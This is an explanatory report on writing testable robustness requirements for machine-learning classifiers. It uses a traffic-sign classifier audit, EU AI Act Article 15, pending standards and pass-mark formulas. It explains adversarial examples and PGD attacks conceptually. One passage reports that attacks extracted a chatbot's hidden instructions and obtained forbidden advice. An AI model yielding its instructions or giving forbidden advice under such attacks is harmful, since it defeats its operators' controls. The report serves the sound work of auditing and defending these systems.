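# Setting technical audit requirements for machine learning classifiers: robustness budgets and limits on background information

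## Audits, classifiers and adversarial examples: the basics

An audit of a machine learning classifier is a structured check of whether the evidence supports a claim about it, for instance that it still reads road signs correctly in heavy rain. Neither ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, nor UNECE R 155, the UN regulation on vehicle cyber security, addresses the weaknesses specific to software that learns from data. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues tried to fill part of that gap in their 2023 paper, *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. They work at ZF, a German car-parts manufacturer, at the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cyber security authority. The paper includes a small audit of a traffic-sign classifier, from requirement to verdict.

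### Classifiers and accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. The program receives the image as a long row of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. It uses these numbers to compute a score for every class on the list, then picks the class with the highest score. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes therefore returns 43 scores for any image, even one of a sign that is not on its list.

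The network learns to classify images from labelled examples rather than handwritten rules. Developers show it these training images and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its scores are close to the right answers, as measured by a loss function.

Accuracy is the share of images in a test set that the classifier labels correctly. If it gets 990 of 1,000 right, its accuracy is 99%. Interpreting this figure requires knowing what the test images show, since the same classifier can do very well in clear daylight and badly in fog. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so reading a 30 km/h limit as 50 lowers it as much as reading a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit.

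### Adversarial examples and threat models

BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* uses that last mistake to illustrate an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker computes a faint pattern and adds it to the picture of the stop sign. People still see a stop sign, but the classifier now gives the speed limit the highest score.

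NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, which targets a finished model in use, rather than a poisoning attack, which tampers with training. Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters have the same weakness. NIST reports that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

A classifier can be highly accurate and still be easy to fool in this way. Accuracy is an average over the images in a test set, whereas an attacker looks for one altered image that the classifier gets wrong. Fog and worn paint also cause errors, but nobody selects them to defeat a particular model. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) therefore separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, and they stress that evidence of resistance to one kind of change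 does not establish resistance to another.

A test against attackers has to specify a threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge are NIST's. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's design and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. White-box access is a very strong assumption about a real criminal, but NIST analyses it anyway, mainly because it shows how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. Keeping the system's details secret gives limited protection, because recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

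The changes an attacker may make must be defined just as exactly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines them as a set S of allowed perturbations. For an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ, where the perturbation δ belongs to S and the classifier's answer for x + δ is not y. Whether that answer is really an error depends on S. If the attacker may change every pixel as much as he likes, he can turn a photograph of a stop sign into a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and the classifier is then right to change its answer.

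### Measuring the size of a change

The usual way to define S is to cap the size of δ, which requires a measure of size called a norm. For example, suppose an image has three grey pixels, with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker alters them to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, so the changes are +0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, ignoring the sign. Here it is 0.04.
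- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

The L∞ and L2 norms are close with three pixels, but they can differ widely on a real image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.04 creates a faint haze, with an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of about 2.2. Changing just one value from 0 to 1 creates a single dot, and both norms equal 1. The haze is therefore a far smaller change than the dot under the L∞ norm, but a larger one under the L2 norm. A test that allows "small changes" without naming the norm doesn't define which changes are allowed. The pixel scale also matters, because many programs store brightness from 0 to 255, where the same haze is a shift of about 10.

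A test's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to an input that the test permits, measured in a stated norm and on a stated scale. Mądry and colleagues used the L∞ norm because other researchers had already studied it as a natural choice. L∞ does not measure what a person would notice, and they named fuller measures of visual similarity as an important direction for later work.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for adversarial examples within such a budget. It repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the model's error and pulls the result back whenever the change exceeds the budget. Mądry and colleagues put it forward as the strongest attack that relies only on the gradient of that error.

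### Test, requirement, audit

People use these words loosely, which causes problems in an audit. A test produces a number. For example, a tester might add random noise of a stated strength to a set of images, run the classifier on them and find an accuracy of 93%. This result describes one model, one set of images and one kind of noise, and it doesn't establish whether 93% is good.

A requirement sets the threshold a result must meet. Owotogbe and colleagues call this threshold the acceptance criterion. In their example, which is similar to the one above, a classifier must keep a specified minimum accuracy on test images with noise of a stated severity. If the minimum is 90%, a classifier that scores 93% on those images passes.

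The audit follows the test, and the classifier can still fail it. An auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and the test result is only one piece of that evidence, alongside logs, documentation, data and code. Suppose the training code shows that the developers trained the network on the same images the tester later used. The 93% was calculated correctly, but it is very little evidence of how the network handles images it wasn't trained on. An auditor who received only the test result would have passed the classifier.

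### The AIMobilityAuditPrep catalogue

The requirements in the 2023 paper come from AIMobilityAuditPrep, a twelve-month project of BSI and ZF. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the page that accompanies the final results, the project aimed to develop generic requirements, test methods and tools for the AI-specific risks of systems in cars, limited to certain aspects. It produced 50 requirements or best practices that cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over a system's whole life, but not fairness or privacy. Some apply to the entire vehicle system and others to the AI component inside it.

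Much of the catalogue adapts methods car engineers already use. According to *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), slides by one of the paper's co-authors, the requirements for entire systems draw partly on test methods in ISO 26262, such as fault injection (deliberately causing a fault to see what happens) and stress tests. The requirements for AI components are partly new.

BSI described the project as a first step towards a Technical Guideline. According to the trade outlet B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up, AIMobilityAudit, was due to run until September 2024 and to include tests on more complex systems. In January 2025 the UN working party on automated vehicles received BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). BSI has since moved beyond cars with a draft of a general AI audit framework, open for comment until the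 end of August 2026, according to *A5* (2026), a notice from the security consultancy usd. The 2023 paper is still a convenient case study because it is short and shows each step from a general requirement to a pass or a fail.

The grading scheme also comes from ISO 26262. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) expresses the risk of a function, from A (lowest) to D (highest). It depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how well they can control it and how severe the injuries could be. For each level, the catalogue marks a requirement as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or not recommended (o), so auditors can choose the requirements that fit the system's risk.

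Alagarswamy and colleagues tried out three of the 50 requirements. All three are marked ++ at every ASIL level from A to D, so those grades do not distinguish them. They do differ in a second set of ratings, which covers how simple each requirement is to apply, how much work it takes to make it concrete for a new use case (the "concretization" effort), how testable it is, and what kind of check it calls for.

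| Requirement | What it demands | Applicability | Concretization | Testability | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Req. 7 | Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Complex | Major | High | Metric-based |
| Req. 30 | Training, test and evaluation datasets are independent of each other | Simple | Minor | High | Evidence-based |
| Req. 33 | Explanations of the model's decisions help to compare the intended design with the trained model | Complex | Minor | Medium | Both |

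(One of von Twickel's slides numbers the last two 14 and 32.)

Auditors check a metric-based requirement by measuring the model, and an evidence-based one by inspecting documents, code and data. The paper does not define the steps of these scales, so the ratings are best read as the judgement of people who had just tried to apply the requirements. Req. 7 is rated high for testability but major for concretization effort, because as printed it does not specify a measure of performance, a worst case or a permitted error. The test is easy to run once someone has specified these, and specifying them is most of the difficulty in auditing robustness.

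### Why traffic signs

To try the requirements out, the team needed a system. They listed ten uses of AI in driving:

- four that act on the vehicle's controls: collision avoidance, lane keeping, lane changing and adaptive cruise control;
- three that do not: global route planning, the traffic-sign assistant and driver monitoring;
- three that supply information to other functions: map-based localization, road-user detection and behaviour prediction.

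They rated the uses against one another on relevance to safety, complexity, how easily someone could attack the AI component, the resources needed to build an example, and how far the results would apply to other uses.

The team ruled out route planning because it has no direct bearing on safety and attacks on it are unrealistic. They ruled out driver monitoring and behaviour prediction because attacks on those are also unrealistic. Collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localization would have needed larger models, and less data is available for them. That left lane keeping, road-user detection and the traffic-sign assistant. The first two matter more for safety, but the team chose the traffic-sign assistant because its lower complexity would let them test more requirements with the resources they had.

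This was a sensible way to begin, but it limits what the example can show. The assistant only displays signs to the driver, and its safety relevance is rated "low". The team assumed it might reach ASIL A, the lowest level, if another system used its output to regulate the car's speed.

The audited model is also only one part of an assistant. In a real car, a detector first finds the sign in the camera image and cuts it out, and the classifier then names it. The team built only the classifier, so their audit doesn't cover signs that a detector would miss. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network design that researchers often use as a baseline, and trained it on the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign images. They did not use augmentation, which adds artificially varied copies of the training images. According to von Twickel, the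 classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary test images.

### Three steps to a verdict

The team followed the same procedure for each requirement. The auditor first selects the parameters that the requirement leaves open and gives a reason for each choice. The auditor then describes the audit procedure, which consists of measurements for a metric-based requirement and inspection of evidence for an evidence-based one. Finally, the auditor gives a verdict of pass or fail.

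Req. 30 shows the procedure at its simplest. It has no parameters, so the first step does not apply. The auditor reads the documentation and the training code and inspects the datasets. The code split the data into three disjoint sets before training, and the sets appeared independent and similar in make-up, so the verdict was a pass. That verdict is open to doubt, because sets that share no image may still not be independent. Two frames of the same sign, filmed a moment apart, can land in different sets. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that images from a recording of a single scene should not end up in different splits, but they do not describe how they checked for this.

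The first step matters far more for Req. 7. The team chose accuracy as the measure of performance, heavy rain as the worst case (with a PGD attack as an alternative) and an accuracy above 90% as the condition for a pass. They justify these choices briefly, assuming that the car drives in Germany, where heavy rain is common, and that 90% is reliable enough for an assistance function. They state that these values only illustrate how to test the requirement, and that a real audit would need a justification from domain experts, who might well choose a different figure for a different level of automation or different driving conditions.

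## Turning a general legal duty into a testable requirement

Req. 7 leaves its key terms open so that it can fit many systems, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act does the same on a larger scale. The article requires every high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it gives no numbers. An auditor can't fail a system under Article 15 until someone has decided what "appropriate" means for that system and how to test for it.

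### What Article 15 covers

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, for example in education, employment or law enforcement. The Act largely leaves cars to the EU's type-approval rules for vehicles, so Article 15 does not directly bind the maker of a traffic-sign assistant. Article 15 is still relevant here because the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules for AI safety components in vehicles, and because many general duties resemble this one.

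The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) maps the Act's terms to those used in machine learning. Article 15(4) requires resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its surroundings, which corresponds to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness. Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its behaviour. This includes resilience against adversarial examples, which the Act treats as a matter of cybersecurity.

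Heavy rain falls under Article 15(4) of the Act and a PGD attack under Article 15(5), so a provider who tested only one would have no evidence that it had met the other duty. The two tests are therefore not alternatives under the Act, although Alagarswamy and colleagues treated them that way.

Nolte and colleagues point out further gaps. The Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models. It requires accuracy without explaining how accuracy relates to measuring robustness, and it does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that the article can't be applied as it stands.

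The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A brief by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains that the Act originally gave providers two years to prepare Annex III systems and three for Annex I products, so the first duties would have started in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

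The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of supporting standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes. The duties will therefore start even if the standards aren't ready.

### Where the standards stand

The EU usually makes a duty like this concrete through harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. Providers may show compliance in some other way, but then they have to justify the numbers they choose.

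The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A European Trade Union Confederation newsletter, ETUC (2026), reported that the draft of that standard had fallen short of the required approval in its public enquiry. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't help decide how much rain a classifier must cope with.

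Robustness is now assigned to Part 5 of the EN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework" (drafts carry the prefix "pr"), and accuracy to Part 4, but Part 2 is easily mistaken for the robustness standard because of its earlier title. In May 2025 Germany's standards institute, DIN, listed Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. A later DIN entry keeps that title, but its abstract describes a document on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg, gives the current topics of the first three parts: logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN opened projects for Parts 4 and 5 on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft for either.

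Parts 4 and 5 may well come too late for the first high-risk duties, which begin in December 2027. DIN opened its later project for Part 2 in September 2025 and dates the German edition of the draft January 2027, sixteen months later. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear in December 2027, and it would still need further work before it became a standard. Parts 4 and 5 could move faster, because the committee had already planned to cover both subjects under the old numbering.

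Some other documents sound as if they might hold the missing numbers:

- prEN 18281, "Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems", is the closest to traffic signs. Portail Qualité lists it as under development. Its title promises ways of measuring accuracy, which is different from a level that a system must reach.
- prEN 18282 contains cybersecurity specifications, so it is the natural home for adversarial examples under Article 15(5). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026.
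- ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. The scope of Part 1, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is limited to background on existing methods. Part 2 deals with the use of formal methods to prove robustness.

No title or scope on this list mentions a pass mark. The clauses of the two European drafts, especially prEN 18282, could still contain some, so someone writing a requirement now should buy the drafts and check. (DIN sells the draft of Part 3 from about €105.) But there is reason not to expect many in the EN 18229 series. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary by an EU-backed standards initiative, describes Part 4 as not specific to any sector, so the same text has to cover both recruitment software and medical scanners. A single accuracy figure for both would make no sense. Parts 4 and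 5 will most likely explain how a provider should choose and justify its own figure.

### The parts of a complete requirement

For now, whoever writes the requirement has to supply what the law leaves out. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness test has to specify the system or component, the expected behaviour, the disturbances, the procedure and the acceptance criteria. The certification company TÜV Austria adds statistical requirements in the audit catalogue it has developed since 2019 with the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Under its approach, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a provider must define the application domain in statistical terms, derive minimum performance requirements from the risks, and pass a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

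Together with a named person who answers for the choices, this makes eight parts:

1. the object under test and its version
2. the quantity to measure
3. the population of inputs, and how to draw a sample from it
4. the disturbance and its size
5. the test procedure
6. the pass mark
7. the confidence that the result must support
8. who justifies each choice

The version has to cover everything that can change the output. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advice chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its operator rebuilt the document collection three times in six weeks. The model's weights did not change, but the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. A sign classifier similarly depends on code that crops and resizes each image before the network receives it. If the requirement named only the network, a developer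 could rewrite that code and keep the old audit result.

The quantity is less obvious than it looks. Suppose classifier A is right on 99% of dry images and 90% of rainy ones, and classifier B on 91% and 89%. A is more accurate in the rain, while B loses far less when the rain starts. Which one is more robust depends on whether the requirement measures accuracy under the disturbance or the drop from normal conditions. For a driver the first seems the better choice, since a sign misread in the rain is just as wrong if the classifier also misreads it in sunshine. (This is the question about accuracy that Article 15 leaves open.)

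The population matters at least as much. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, the system can score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means that the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right. Unless the requirement specifies the sampling rule, the same system can pass or fail depending on how the tester picks the parts. Their catalogue asks for a description precise enough for an outsider to draw a comparable sample and repeat the test.

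A traffic sign classifier with 43 classes has the same problem. Some signs are much rarer than others, so a random sample will contain few of them. Testing equal numbers from each class only partly helps. A classifier that misreads every image in four classes and reads the other 39 perfectly scores 90.7% on such a sample, so it would pass a 90% requirement even if one of the four were the stop sign. A requirement for signs should therefore set a minimum score for each class, or at least for the classes where a mistake is dangerous.

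The requirement should quantify the disturbance as well as name it. "Heavy rain" needs an amount, and an attack needs a budget ε with its norm and pixel scale. The requirement should also say whether the rain has to be real. TÜV Austria's auditors report that a typical mistake is to simulate an operating condition with image filters instead of collecting pictures of it, so the real condition never appears in training or testing. Filtered images can be a sensible first test, but passing it is evidence only of how the classifier handles the filter. Someone still has to argue that real rain affects the classifier in the same way.

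The procedure includes the tool, its version and its settings, and Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to explain any departure from the defaults. The required confidence level makes it less likely that a classifier passes by luck. In an example by Schweighofer and colleagues with a 90% pass mark, 94 correct answers out of 100 are too few to rule out a lucky sample, but 188 out of 200 are enough.

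The last part, who justifies the choices, is the easiest to leave out because the test runs without it. The omission becomes a problem only when somebody asks why the pass mark is 90% and nobody can answer. In its catalogue, TÜV Austria asks providers to specify the requirements before development starts. That order is worth insisting on, because a developer who already knows that the model scores 91% can easily argue for a pass mark of 90%.

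### Req. 7 as a template

In its original wording, Req. 7 asks for performance that is "compliant to the allowed worst-case error". With the eight parts written out as blanks, it becomes:

> [Object, version] reaches at least [pass mark] in [quantity] on inputs drawn from [population] by [sampling rule], under [disturbance] of [size], as measured by [procedure] with [confidence]. [Name] justifies each of these values.

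The table compares these blanks with the choices that Alagarswamy and colleagues set out for Req. 7. It shows the disturbance and its size separately because the choices fix only one of them.

| Part | What the stated choices supply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The ResNet-18 classifier that the team trained, without the rest of the assistant | Filled |
| Quantity | Accuracy | Filled |
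| Input population | Signs from the GTSRB collection, for a car that drives in Germany | Partly filled: no rule for drawing images from German roads |
| Disturbance | Heavy rain, or a PGD attack | Filled |
| Size of the disturbance | "Heavy rain" fixes no amount and "a PGD attack" fixes no ε | Open |
| Test procedure | Accuracy on the disturbed images | Partly filled: the result depends on how the tester produces the rain or runs the attack |
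| Pass mark | Above 90% | Filled, as an illustration |
| Confidence | "Above 90%" could refer to the sample or to all such images | Open |
| Who justifies | The team gives brief reasons and would want domain experts in a real audit | Partly filled |

The team filled in the details that Req. 7 plainly requires. The details left open are easier to miss and can affect the verdict just as much. If "heavy rain" is undefined, one tester might use a shower and another a cloudburst. The same classifier might score 97% in the first and 70% in the second, and both testers could report in good faith that they had used heavy rain.

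A complete version could read as follows. The values are only illustrations.

> Release 4.1 of the classifier, including its cropping and resizing code, correctly labels at least 90% of images in each of its 43 classes. The tester draws the same number of images per class at random from recordings made on German public roads in rainfall of 10 to 50 mm an hour. The training data includes no recordings from the same drives. For each class, the test must reject the hypothesis that accuracy is below 90% at the 5% significance level. The vehicle maker's head of functional safety justifies each value in writing before the test.

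This version is much longer than the original and harder to meet. Finding enough pictures of 43 different signs in heavy rain would take a lot of work, and the maker may well argue for a filter or for fewer classes. That argument is useful, and it would never come up under the original wording, because the tester would settle the matter alone. A second requirement would have to cover the attack, with ε replacing rainfall and the attack's settings included in the procedure.

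### A pass mark based on the provider's own claim

The template still needs a pass mark from somewhere. Paul and Nandy propose a formula for it. Their framework turns the Act's high-risk requirements into 43 automatic checks that run whenever a developer releases a new version. They wrote it for generative AI such as chatbots, but the formula works for any system with a measurable pass rate:

τ = max(floor, baseline − δ)

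Here τ (tau) is the threshold the system has to reach. The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claims in the technical documentation, which the Act requires anyway. The tolerated loss, δ, is how far the system may fall below that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, which Paul and Nandy would take from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once there is one.

Suppose a provider claims a score of 92%, tolerates a loss of 3 points and must meet a floor of 85%. The threshold is 89%, the claim minus the tolerated loss, because that is higher than the floor. A system that scores 90% passes, but one that scores 88% fails even though it is above the floor, because it is more than 3 points below the claim.

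The check then compares the measured score with τ, and τ with the floor. If the software computes τ from the formula, the second comparison always passes, because τ is the larger of two numbers and one of them is the floor. It can only catch a threshold that someone typed in by hand. The record is more valuable, because the software stores the baseline, the tolerated loss and the floor with their sources, so an assessor can dispute each one. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that people must still make the judgement the Act leaves to them, but the record makes that judgement visible.

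The weakness is that the provider chooses the baseline. The table shows what happens to a system that actually scores 88% when its provider claims a higher or lower score, with the same tolerated loss and floor.

| Claimed baseline | Claim minus 3 points | Threshold τ | Verdict at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 92% | Fail |
| 92% | 89% | 89% | Fail |
| 90% | 87% | 87% | Pass |
| 88% | 85% | 85% | Pass |
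| 80% | 77% | 85% | Pass |

The system is the same in every row. A provider can turn a fail into a pass by claiming 90% instead of 92%, and can lower the threshold as far as 85% by claiming 88% or less. With a claim of 92%, raising the tolerated loss to 7 points also lowers the threshold to 85%. Because the provider declares both numbers, a provider determined to pass can always bring the threshold down to the 85% floor.

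Customers may also push providers to promise more. A carmaker that reads the documentation and cares about robustness will probably not choose the classifier whose supplier promises less. The formula is best suited to the narrower job of catching a system that has become worse than its provider claims. It does that well, and the chatbot with the rebuilt document collection shows that this happens.

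In this formula, whether the promised level is good enough depends entirely on the floor. A floor taken from a benchmark reflects what existing systems achieve. If every available classifier does badly against a certain attack, the floor will be low, and a system can meet it and still be unsafe. Part 5 is the harmonised standard that could supply a better floor for traffic signs, but it has no draft yet.

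Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two commercial systems. On the chatbot, it found the same eight problems as a manual expert audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is good evidence that the checks save labour, but little evidence about the thresholds. In one of the checks, 23% of attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was not allowed to give. Paul and Nandy count both results as failures against the threshold τ. But they don't report τ or the three numbers behind it, even though the paper's main commitment is to declare such numbers, so a reader can't recompute the verdict.

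### Who should fix the number

The provider's own claim may be a shaky basis for a pass mark, but Owotogbe and colleagues advise against having a standard fix one for everyone. They think standards should specify what an audit has to define, document and report, including the minimum evidence and the auditor's access, without mandating a single test, metric or threshold. Their main reason is that a test that suits one field can mislead in another, because operating conditions and the consequences of failure differ. Under their approach, thresholds would vary with the domain, the type of system and the risk, and anyone who departed from common practice would have to justify it.

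The study by Owotogbe and colleagues is the broadest on the subject so far. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and used them to derive 43 requirements for a robustness audit, such as defining the scope and documenting the evidence. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale. 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the team dropped none of the requirements.

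The survey does little to settle the dispute over thresholds, though. About 83% of respondents agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, and 86% agreed that audits should adapt to the domain, so at least 88 of the 128 agreed with both. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, and they could support a common metric while wanting a different pass mark for every product. The sample was also fairly inexperienced. About 40% had assessed or audited robustness for less than a year and another 41% for one to three years, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. The written comments are more helpful. Several respondents asked for a balance between standardisation and flexibility, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems.

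TÜV Austria's catalogue uses adaptable thresholds. As Schweighofer and colleagues describe it, the provider takes initial thresholds from the business case and legal obligations, then refines them through a risk analysis. The result is a set of minimum performance requirements for one system in one application domain. A sign reader that only informs the driver could have a lower threshold than one that controls the car's speed, and the file would record the reason. This process ties the threshold to possible harm, whereas Paul and Nandy's formula does so only through its floor.

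The catalogue also leaves much to the provider. It makes the strictness of the statistical test depend on the residual risk that the developers are willing to bear. But if a classifier misreads a stop sign, the people at the junction bear most of that risk, and they had no say in the risk analysis. An auditor can object to a weak analysis, but without an outside figure to compare it with, the objection is just one expert's opinion against another's.

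The best argument for common numbers is that they leave a provider less room to pick a pass mark that its product happens to meet. They also make results comparable. If one supplier reports 93% in its own version of heavy rain and another reports 88% in a different one, a carmaker learns almost nothing about which classifier is better. Owotogbe and colleagues accept this point. They want similar claims to be tested with the same measures and the same rules for an acceptable result, but they oppose using one number for dissimilar claims.

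On this reading, the two sides are closer than they first appear, and the question is how narrow a category has to be before one number can serve it. "High-risk AI systems" is far too broad, but "classifiers that read German traffic signs for a display" may be narrow enough. For a category like that, a body other than the provider could set the quantity to be measured, the sampling rule, the test procedure and a minimum threshold. The provider would then have to justify its own threshold, at or above that minimum, from its own risk analysis. Results would be comparable because providers would share the same test, even where their thresholds differed. The EN 18229 series is sector-neutral and can't set these minimums, so they would have to come from bodies that know the sector, in this case those that write the rules for vehicles.

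Someone would still have to choose a common number. In the EU, that would be a technical committee, CEN and CENELEC's JTC 21 for the AI Act, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission sends observers but does not draft the standard. Some of the experts may work for companies that will have to meet the standard, so the committee's number could also be self-serving, though less visibly than one a provider sets for itself. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more open.

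## Choosing the worst case to test

A classifier can perform well in rain and badly with stickers, so the audit result depends on which of the two the auditor tests. Req. 7 refers to the "allowed worst-case error", which implies that each system has a single worst case. The possible worst cases differ in their cause, in how a tester sets their strength and in the consequences of failure.

| Disturbance | Cause | How to set its strength | What a failure shows |
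|---|---|---|---|
| Natural conditions, such as rain, low sun or dirt | Weather, light and wear | In physical units such as millimetres of rain an hour, or in levels on a benchmark's scale | The classifier will probably misread signs in ordinary driving |
| Physical attacks, such as stickers, posters or projections | A person at the roadside | By the size and position of the object and the distances at which it has to work | Someone with no access to the car can cause an error |
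| Digital attacks on the pixel values | A person who can alter the image between the camera and the classifier | By a perturbation budget ε | Wrong answers lie close to ordinary images, whether or not anyone can exploit them |

### The heavy-rain test

Alagarswamy and colleagues used heavy rain as their main example. Their procedure allows photographs taken in real rain, but they simulated the rain by running sign images from the GTSRB collection through the heavy-rain filter in albumentations, a software library for altering images. The classifier labelled 2,580 of the altered images and got about 79% right. The pass mark was above 90%, so it failed.

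The classifier got roughly 540 of the 2,580 images wrong. At its usual accuracy of over 99%, it would have missed fewer than 26. An unlucky sample can't explain a score 11 points below the pass mark. The test set has exactly enough images for 60 in each of the 43 classes, so the team probably tested all classes equally, but the paper gives no score for any single class.

It is less clear whether the 79% is evidence about real rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues note that domain experts would have to assess the filter's settings, such as the strength and structure of the drops. The "heavy" setting has to match an amount of rain that falls on German roads, and the altered image has to contain the effects of rain that confuse a classifier. Real rain also wets the windscreen, darkens the sky and makes signs reflect headlights. It falls on the whole scene, so it can make the detector miss a sign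 or crop it badly, whereas the team applied the filter to images that already showed little more than the sign.

A direct comparison would be more convincing than an expert's opinion of the pictures. A tester could photograph the same signs from the same spots in dry weather and in measured rain, apply the filter to the dry photographs, and run several classifiers on both rainy sets. If accuracy falls by a similar amount on both sets, and mostly on the same signs, the filter can substitute for that amount of rain with that camera. If a classifier scores 79% on the filtered photographs but 93% on those taken in real rain, the audit has failed a good classifier.

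The opposite error is more dangerous, and developers can cause it unintentionally. The team trained its network without augmentation, so an obvious fix after the failed test would be to add filtered images to the training set. The classifier would then do better on filtered images, but it might not read signs any better in the rain.

### Grading the severity of natural conditions

Benchmarks for common corruptions, the everyday ways an image gets worse, usually grade each one by levels of severity. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) describes a student competition that used CURE-TSD, a traffic-sign dataset with multiple levels of rain, snow, haze, brightness, darkness, shadow, blur, lost colour, coding errors, dirty lens and noise. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows the levels of rain and snow next to real photographs so readers can compare them by eye.

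Levels make a test repeatable and show how a classifier gets worse. If a classifier scores 97%, 95%, 93%, 91% and 60% at five levels of rain, a single test at level 4 would miss the sharp drop at level 5. But levels only rank the images, so someone who writes "90% at level 3" still has to argue that level 3 resembles the rain the car will meet. A sensible upper limit is the point where people can no longer read the sign, which is the idea in the title of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022).

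A stricter method tests a range of changes to an image instead of a single level. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) count an image as robust to rotation of up to 15 degrees only if they find no angle in that range at which the classifier mislabels it. The rain test altered each image only once. Under the stricter rule, trying more patterns of drops on each image could lower the 79% but not raise it.

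Berghoff and colleagues tested two GTSRB classifiers, with ordinary accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. Both scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They did much worse when some parts of the image became brighter and others darker, which is closer to what sunlight does to a sign. A requirement that only specifies "changes in brightness" would let the tester choose the easier, uniform change.

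Combinations of changes are harder still. In one example, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to rescaling, but only 85.5% to both together. At most 12.3% of the images failed either separate test, so at least 87.7% passed both. Therefore, at least 2.2% failed only when the two changes were combined. Separate tests would have missed those images, however many were run. Such combinations also occur in practice, since rain on a real road often comes with poor light.

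### Stickers, posters and projections

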